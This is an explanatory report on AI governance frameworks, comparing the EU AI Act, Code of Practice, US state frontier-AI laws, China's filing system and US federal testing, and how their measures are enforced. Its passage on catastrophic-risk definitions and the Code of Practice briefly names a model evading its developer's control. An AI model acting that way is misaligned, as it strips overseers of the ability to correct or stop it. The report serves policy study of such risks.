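# How AI governance frameworks mitigate risk, and how their measures are enforced

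## What is a mitigation measure, and what makes it enforceable?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that direct how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with risks, such as a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their sex, a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Most of the documents date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made capable AI available to the general public. Their force varies widely. A company that breaches the European Union's AI Act can be fined a share of its worldwide turnover, while other documents are not binding. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices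 into legal requirements.

A governance framework is any document that sets out how people should manage AI risks, whether a legislature, a standards body or a company wrote it. "Framework" can also refer more narrowly to an AI developer's safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses severe risks, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

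A mitigation measure is an action that lowers the likelihood or the impact of a harm from AI. This definition follows the usual idea of risk, which the AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). For example, training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents makes an attack less likely, and a procedure for cutting off a hijacked account limits the damage.

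Testing is a less obvious case, because a test lowers risk only if someone changes the model, or holds it back, when the results are bad. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lists assessment and mitigation as separate items (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But a definition of mitigation would exclude most of what lawmakers ask for if it left out testing, reporting and disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks and finds four obligations common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks, and mitigate them. Only the last is mitigation in the narrow sense, but the wider sense, which covers all four, is the useful one for questions of enforcement.

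An enforcement mechanism is the means by which someone detects a failure to carry out a measure and imposes a consequence for it. It needs both parts. A regulator that can impose large fines but can't see what a company is doing is a weak mechanism, as is a well-informed public with no power to act.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is what people use: a model combined with an interface and any other components it needs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The distinction between models and systems determines which part of the AI Act applies.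 The Act's "high-risk" rules cover systems with particular uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes CV-sorting and credit scoring among its examples. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, regardless of how they are later used.

The Act also sorts companies by role. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software firm builds a triage tool on top of it, and a hospital buys the tool. The laboratory is the provider of the model and the firm is the provider of the system, because each supplies a product under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is neither a provider nor a deployer, since the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

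A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task competently, and other firms can build it into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators tend to use the amount of computation in training instead. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOPs), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The EU's nearest equivalent is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The American state laws use the narrower concept of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single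 incident of certain kinds.

### Five questions about any measure

Calling a measure "binding" or "voluntary" does not settle how much it can make a company do. Five questions get further:

1. Who owes it?
2. How precise is the wording?
3. Who can detect a breach?
4. Who can act on a breach?
5. What is the consequence?

Most frontier AI frameworks include some form of testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. This measure may be only a company's promise, made in a paragraph of the safety framework on its website.

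The company has committed to run the test, but not to anyone in particular. It chose the wording, which may specify named tests and numerical thresholds or may require very little, and it can change that wording the week before a launch. The staff who should have run the tests are the first to know of a breach. Outside evaluators find out if the company gives them access, and everyone else relies on what the company publishes. If the news gets out, only journalists, customers, investors and employees can respond, unless a general law applies, such as one against deceiving consumers. Their response may lead to embarrassment, lost business and perhaps some resignations, but nobody can make the company run the test. Those consequences may still matter a good deal to a company that sells to banks and governments.

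The EU's AI Act makes this kind of test a statutory duty. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it is clear who is responsible.

The second does not. Providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The article lists no dangerous capabilities, sets no pass mark, and does not state that evaluation must happen before release. That timing appears in the preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, but a recital only helps courts interpret a duty and cannot create one. CSIS calls the Act's obligations for these models broadly worded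 and notes that legislators left the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies may choose whether to sign. A provider that stays outside the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. A careful company promise can therefore be more precise than the statute.

The statute supplies the remaining three answers. To detect a breach, the European Commission can demand documents and information, according to its *Article 91* page. If those prove insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate the model itself. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, according to its *Article 92* page. The Commission also acts on breaches. It may request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall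 the model, according to its *Article 93* page. It may also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The grounds on its *Article 101* page include supplying misleading information and refusing access to the model, since refusing access would otherwise be a provider's easiest defence.

A large fine can be a weak deterrent if authorities rarely detect breaches or rarely pursue those they detect, because the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probabilities of detection and pursuit. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If, hypothetically, authorities detected one breach in ten and pursued half of those, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000 per violation, excluding any damage to the company's reputation. Doubling either the detection rate or the maximum fine would double that amount.

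Illinois's law, SB 315, closely follows California's on who owes the main duties and what those duties are, and both states leave enforcement to the attorney general. The laws differ mainly in how compliance is checked. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California relies more on developers' own reports and on employees, whom it protects from retaliation if they disclose a violation.

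### A scale of enforceability

The answers to the five questions give a rough ranking of the measures, from those nobody can enforce to those that can stop a product from reaching its customers.

1. Statement of principle. Governments or companies endorse a general aim, such as that AI should be safe and transparent. The principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, are the standard example. No particular company owes any particular act.
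2. Public promise. A named company undertakes to do a named thing. Safety frameworks began this way, and so did the Seoul commitments, which CSIS counts 20 leading AI companies as having signed.
3. Promise with reporting. The company also answers a common set of questions, and a third party publishes the answers where anyone can compare them. The G7's reporting framework, which the OECD runs, works like this. Omissions become easier to spot, though the penalty is still only embarrassment.
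4. Certified standard. An accredited body audits the company against a published text and can refuse or withdraw a certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, a certificate typically lasts three years with annual audits in between, according to Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*.
5. Promise that a law requires the company to keep. SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to write a safety framework under ten headings, publish it and comply with it. The developer decides most of the content. The attorney general can sue if it then departs from its own text.
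6. Statutory duty with fines. The legislature sets the obligation itself, as in the AI Act's requirement to evaluate models, and an authority or court can impose a financial penalty.
7. Power to keep or take a product off the market. An authority can block a release, order a withdrawal or ban a use altogether. The AI Act prohibits nine practices outright, among them social scoring and, since December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

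Parts of this order are debatable. A certificate could rank higher because it involves an outside auditor, which many statutory duties do not. It ranks below the legal levels here because a company can choose to give it up. Its scope is also limited. Dhiman points out that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and not the sale of any specific system, so a certificate cannot replace legal conformity with the AI Act.

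SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer may revise that framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that commits to little in its framework therefore has few obligations under the statute beyond its separate duties to report incidents and not to mislead.

The highest level can also be a formality. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not the model's safety.

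### The main frameworks

The scale ranks individual measures, and one document can contain measures at several levels. The table gives the legal status of each framework as a whole in December 2026.

| Framework | Issuer | Date | Legal status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force 1 August 2024; duties apply in stages | Binding regulation | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models |
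| Code of Practice | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Model providers that sign |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Binding statute | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Statute, binding from 2027 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
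| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; main duties from 2028 | Statute, binding from 2027 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | In force 15 August 2023 | Binding administrative rules | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
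| South Korea's AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Passed December 2024; in force 22 January 2026 | Binding statute | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | National Diet | Passed May 2025; fully in force September 2025 | Statute without penalties | Mainly the government; businesses have a duty to cooperate |
| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 | Treaty | States that ratify it; companies only through national law |
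| OECD principles | OECD | May 2019; revised May 2024 | Non-binding recommendation | Nobody; governments endorse it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | 26 January 2023 | Voluntary guidance, without certification | Nobody; organisations may adopt it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | December 2023 | Voluntary standard, with certification | Organisations that seek a certificate |
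| G7 reporting framework | G7 and OECD | February 2025 | Voluntary | Developers that choose to report |
| Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments, with companies | May 2024 | Voluntary | Signatory companies, without legal force |
| Company safety frameworks | Individual developers | From 2023 | Voluntary in origin; California requires large developers to have one and follow it | The company that writes it |

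Some of these dates have changed. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Dhiman records that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. New York's law also changed after the governor first signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the negotiation that produced the final text. Accounts of the law from before March 2026 often describe thresholds that no longer apply.

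The legal status column can also mislead. Japan's Act is a statute, but it carries no penalties, so a company that ignores it risks little more than one that ignores a public promise. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it helps companies meet legal duties, and the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

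## What do the frameworks ask for, and where do they differ?

Most of these documents call for much the same measures from AI developers. They differ more on which companies and models the duties should cover, and on how severe a harm must be to count.

### The most common measures

An MIT-led group made the widest count of mitigation measures. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted all 831 measures from thirteen widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. These included guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the British government, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and several research reports. People ended up doing the extraction because language models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures. The team grouped the measures by theme, then tested the grouping on further documents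 and revised it. After three rounds, they had four categories with 23 subcategories. Sixteen measures, including "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

The largest category is operational processes, such as testing and monitoring, with 295 measures (36%). Governance and oversight has 248, and transparency and accountability has 171. The smallest is technical and security safeguards, which secure the model or constrain its behaviour, with 101 (12%). Coverage is also uneven among the subcategories.

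| Subcategory | What it includes | Measures | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | Internal and external checks on models, infrastructure and compliance | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | Procedures for identifying, evaluating and managing risks | 125 | 13 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Watching model behaviour, use and effects after release | 50 | 9 |
| Incident reporting | Telling authorities or other companies about failures and near misses | 30 | 11 |
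| Whistleblower protection | Confidential channels and bans on retaliation | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | Training methods that make a model follow human values and intentions | 9 | 5 |
| Staged deployment | Releasing to a few users first and widening access after safety checks | 8 | 5 |

These numbers measure how much attention each topic gets. NIST's profile for generative AI supplied 203 of the measures and the British document 170, together 45% of the total, so a topic that is split into many measures in either document will look popular. The draft Code of Practice contributed only 16. Counting documents instead of measures gives a different impression. Incident reporting makes up less than 4% of the measures but appears in eleven of the thirteen documents, and whistleblower protection appears in more than half.

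A high count also doesn't show that a measure works. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate effectiveness or cost, and they warn that frequency may not reflect importance or adoption. Testing has many entries partly because there are many things to test. A document only has to recommend staged deployment once, so it could have a low count even if it is one of the best measures on the list.

All thirteen documents refer to risk management, but they differ on what it includes. The paper cites an earlier survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, apparently because many did not know what it was. Four documents never link their measures to particular risks, which makes it hard to judge whether a measure suits its purpose. None of the thirteen was a law in force, so the count reflects what experts, officials and standards bodies thought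 developers should do. They recommended more measures than any legislature has made compulsory.

### The shared core of the frontier rules

The CSIS comparison, which runs to June 2026, focuses more on legislation. Six of its nine frameworks are state bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model law proposed by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

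Besides the four obligations common to all nine frameworks (a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation), CSIS finds two that are nearly universal. Every framework except Anthropic's calls for security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it). All but the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments protect whistleblowers. The frameworks differ more on how quickly companies must report incidents, and legislators have repeatedly added independent audit requirements to bills and then removed them.

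The frameworks agree on so much, in CSIS's account, because they developed together, with the same academics, campaigners and companies involved on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS doubts that the EU exported its rules to the United States. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. The major developers had also already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though with uneven reporting, according to the findings in SB 53 (in the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

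So the convergence is good evidence that large developers can accept these four measures, but only weak evidence that the measures are enough. CSIS itself calls them a minimum common denominator. Most of the more demanding ideas disappeared. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later state bills kept that requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment removed New York's original ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

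### Which companies and models the rules reach

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers, auditors and operators of large computing clusters. The laws that passed cover fewer parties. California and New York regulate only frontier developers, those that have trained or begun training a frontier model. A hospital that buys access to such a model, or a start-up that builds an app on it, has no duties under either law. Illinois also imposes duties on the auditors it requires. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the models' providers, with light transparency duties for firms that retrain someone else's model.

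The computation thresholds that decide which models matter are lower in the EU than in the American states.

| Test | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | EU | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | A basic transparency report, incident reporting, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
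| More than 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | California, New York, Illinois | All of that, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; in Illinois also a yearly audit |

The revenue figure includes affiliated companies and refers to the previous calendar year. SB 53 puts the lighter duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, although CSIS describes the law as covering only models whose developer passes both tests. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tiers.

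Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe and across the United States. The model is at five times the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk and the company takes on both sets of European duties. California's SB 53 does not apply, because the model is at half the state's 10^26 threshold. The company's revenue doesn't change this, since the revenue test only separates large frontier developers from small ones. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, will not apply either. Michigan's bill might cover the company if it passed unchanged, since its threshold is based on money spent on computation, not FLOPs.

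Now suppose the company improves the model with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its answers. Later training counts towards the state threshold, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the model exceeds it. With $2 billion in revenue, the company then owes the full set of duties, whereas with $300 million it would owe only the lighter ones.

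CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's stricter rules reached about six times as many models as the state laws could. These counts rely on outside estimates of training runs and were probably too low by December, but the EU's rules would still cover more models because their threshold is lower.

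Computation is very useful as a legal test because a developer can usually calculate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model with a reported cost of only $6 million (CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher). New York's legislators responded with a clause on distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, but later dropped it. The clause would have missed any small, powerful model built by another method.

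The EU allows for discretion on both sides of its threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by using the model's capabilities to show that it poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

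A draft of California's SB 53 included a weaker measure, later dropped, that told the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but extending the law would still have required new legislation. The enacted version has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. It can only recommend changes, so a small but dangerous model would stay outside the law until the legislature acted. California's approach gives companies more certainty, but the European one is better suited to a field where the cost of a given capability keeps falling, provided the Commission identifies the right models in time.

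### How bad a harm has to be

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, with thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Meeting either threshold is enough, although CSIS's summary joins them with "and". New York's original act set the casualty threshold at 100 people, as did a draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analysed.

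Size is only part of the definition. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

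The laws also exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

These conditions exclude some harms large enough to meet the numerical thresholds. If a criminal gang used a frontier model to write the code for an attack that did $2 billion of damage to hospitals, and directed the work throughout, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because the model acted under human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, those deaths would also be excluded, because they would not come from a single incident and encouraging suicide is not on the list of conduct. Other laws may well apply in both cases, but the developer would have no duty under these statutes to look for such risks in advance.

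The EU's Code of Practice covers a broader range of risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as risks to society such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. CSIS also contrasts the American casualty figures with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which can be the death of one person, serious harm to property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. That comparison slightly overstates the gap, because a serious incident is something a provider has to report after it happens. Its American counterpart is the "critical safety incident", which includes a single death or injury if it results from a stolen model or from loss of control. The American list of incidents is still shorter, and CSIS is still right overall that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law.

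### Which risks have enforcement behind them

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, looked beyond severe risks from frontier models and scored 21 instruments against 29 kinds of risk, from loss of control to unemployment. The instruments ranged from the AI Act to company safety frameworks and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from the 2023 AI summit in Britain. A document scored 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk only in a preamble or statement of principles, 2 if it set out specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed them.

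The mean score across all 609 combinations was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight domains, giving 168 combinations of a document and a domain. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1 and 10% scored 2. Only 2%, or three or four combinations, scored 3, and nearly all of them were in the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

Some documents scored much higher in their own field. Anthropic's safety framework averaged 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 for the AI Act. On economic risks, Anthropic's framework scored only 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0.0. According to Franklin, companies write detailed rules for risks that could get in the way of selling their models, but have little reason to write any about their own market power. That fits the scores, but a simpler explanation could be that people wouldn't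 expect a policy on bioweapons and hacking to include rules on unemployment.

Specialised documents also lower the mean, because they score zero on subjects outside their remit. A risk doesn't need 21 documents to address it, since one enforceable law would be enough where it applies. The mean of 0.64 therefore shows that a typical document covers a typical risk only lightly. Each risk's highest score would be a better guide to how many risks have no rule at all.

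The scores are also one author's judgement, although Franklin published the reasoning and excerpts behind them and invited corrections. They date from April 2026, before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect that August. Because Franklin scored what the texts require, the change might not have affected many scores, but it made the AI Act's existing enforcement provisions more effective in practice.

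A much larger and rougher survey, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, supports the finding about neglected risks. It uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents by the risks they address. The documents come from a March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, an archive that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in 2024. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain that one person reads each document and applies any of 77 labels that fit, and a second person checks the result. An earlier version of the survey's results, the initiative's *AI Governance Map*, found that security weaknesses, privacy, unreliable performance and lack of transparency were among the risks covered by the most documents. The concentration of power, environmental harm and the devaluation of human work and culture were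 among those covered by the fewest.

Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law, so the map is a poor guide to which rules are binding worldwide. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that its classifier tends to count documents as covering risks they don't really address. This makes the high counts more doubtful than the low ones. If few documents are counted as addressing the concentration of power despite this bias, the neglect is probably real.

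AGORA is also one of the few sources that records why anyone would comply. One of its five groups of labels, "incentives for compliance", covers both punishments and rewards, including fines, subsidies and access to business, such as the right to trade at all or preference in public contracts. This is usefully broader than the usual idea of enforcement, since a company that wants government customers may care more about losing a contract than about a $1 million fine. The archive's entry for SB 53 has sixteen labels for governance strategies and two for incentives, but AGORA has far more strategy labels to assign, so the ratio means little.

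A count of penalties in AGORA would also be too low. The archive generally leaves out laws older than modern machine learning, even those that directly affect AI companies. It therefore omits the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, though a regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI would qualify. An AI developer that deceives its customers or discriminates against job applicants can break laws that none of these comparisons score.

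## What must be assessed before release, and can anyone stop a release?

Almost every framework calls for some assessment of a model or system before its public release. Far fewer give anyone except the developer the power to stop a release when the results are bad. Among the main regimes, only China's makes a company wait for an official answer before it opens a chatbot to the public. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own at the government's request.

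### High-risk systems in the EU

A firm that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, will have to complete a conformity assessment before it puts the product on sale, because recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027. The process has five main steps.

1. Risk management. The firm identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It reduces them, tests the system against thresholds it has set in advance, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
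2. Documentation. It compiles a technical file on the design, the training data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight.
3. Assessment. It checks the file and its own quality management procedures against the Act's requirements.
4. Declaration and CE marking. It signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and applies the CE mark that also appears on toys and kettles.
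5. Registration. It enters the product in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

The EU AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement, Article 43 has providers assess their own systems, with no outside body involved. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, providers may do this only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to check products. AI that forms part of a medical device or a lift goes through whatever outside check the law on that product already requires.

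A notified body reads the technical file, can ask for further tests and can inspect the training data. If it finds that the system does not meet the requirements, it refuses the certificate and gives its reasons, and the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. The notified body therefore has a veto, but the provider chooses and pays it, a weakness shared with other kinds of certification. The Act tries to prevent providers from shopping around by requiring them to declare that they have not made the same application elsewhere, and by requiring notified bodies to inform one another of refusals.

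The CV firm faces no such check. Suppose its tests show the software ranks older applicants slightly lower, and the firm decides the remaining bias is acceptable. It records its reasoning in the technical file, which stays with the firm unless a national authority asks for it. The public sees only the database entry, which gives basic facts such as the software's name and purpose. An authority that disagrees can order changes or take the software off the market, but only if it learns of the problem, and by then employers may have used the software on thousands of people. The firm must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software.

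Self-assessment is still more than a formality, because the firm has to record what it tested and what it accepted, and someone has to sign the declaration. An investigator can later compare this record with the facts, but self-assessment doesn't give anyone a chance to object before release.

### The EU's most capable models

The EU does not license general-purpose models before release, even those with systemic risk. They need no CE mark, and no notified body assesses them. Article 55 requires evaluations but sets no standard that a model must meet to pass. The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing procedure for companies that sign it.

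A signatory first identifies the risks to assess. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks its model might pose. For each risk, it then gathers evidence, runs evaluations, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.

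The next step is the closest the EU comes to a rule for stopping a release. The signatory must define in advance, in its own safety framework, the levels of risk it will accept, usually in terms of what a model can do. It compares the evidence with those levels and leaves a margin for error, since evaluations can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must either add safeguards and assess the model again or hold the model back.

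For example, a company might decide not to release a model that substantially helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, unless its safeguards reliably block that help. If the company then finds in testing that the model gives such help with the safeguards off, it has to show that the safeguards work well enough. But the company chose the threshold, and its own staff will probably run most of the tests and decide what "reliably" means. The code calls for independent evaluators in many cases, although they have no veto either.

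The company must give the AI Office its full safety case in a document called a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. It may take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report first, so the office may not see the full safety case until the model is already in use.

The Commission should at least know that a model is coming, because the provider must notify it within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and training usually ends well before release. The AI Office could ask questions at that point, but the provider can launch without its approval. The Commission can restrict or recall a model only if officials spot a problem and act on it, whereas under a licensing system the company would have to persuade them before release.

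### China's filing system

Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires companies to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. Regulators have interpreted this broadly to cover most chatbots open to the public. A company that uses a model only internally does not need to file.

The company first assesses itself. A technical document from a national standards committee, published in February 2024, set out how, and a national standard with a similar approach took over in November 2025. The 2024 text is unusually specific:

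- People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

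The limit on excessive refusals is sensible, because a model that refused everything would pass any test for harmful answers. The numbers are also more precise than anything in the EU's code or the American state laws.

The company then submits its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can test the model themselves before the file goes to the national regulator. The company has to wait for its filing number before it opens the service, so in practice the filing works like a licence. Products that only call on an already filed model can instead register with the provincial office, which is easier.

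The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has continued to grow. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass, but not the test results or a list of refusals, so it is hard to tell how often the system stops a product, or how many companies change a product to pass, or abandon it.

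China's system is the strongest example of a power to refuse a release, but many of its tests have little to do with the severe risks in the EU's code. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model that handled questions about these risks well could pass even if it gave useful help with a cyberattack.

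### The American states

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report from a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require anyone to approve the report before the model is released.

A developer could report that its model failed a test and still release it. Publishing the result would satisfy the duty to disclose, and the release would break the law only if it violated the developer's own safety framework, which must explain how the company uses its assessments to decide whether to deploy. The attorney general could then sue, but the model would already have been released. New York and Illinois take the same approach, and the disclosure statement New York requires does not cover a model's safety.

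### Federal testing agreements

The US government tests some models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. CAISI relies on agreements with developers, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

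Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that the models' refusals would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers get tests they may not be able to run themselves, particularly on weapons, where the relevant knowledge is secret.

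CAISI's testing gives the government information. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving officials a clear view of what AI can do, and it mentions no power to delay a launch. If CAISI's testers concluded that a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the developer or find another agency with the power to act.

### The executive order of June 2026

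In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the government began to look for firmer measures. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model is covered.

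The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to these partners. The order sets no limit on how long the model may then stay with them, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

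The order does not require developers to take part, and an explicit clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out most of the risks that the EU's code requires developers to assess.

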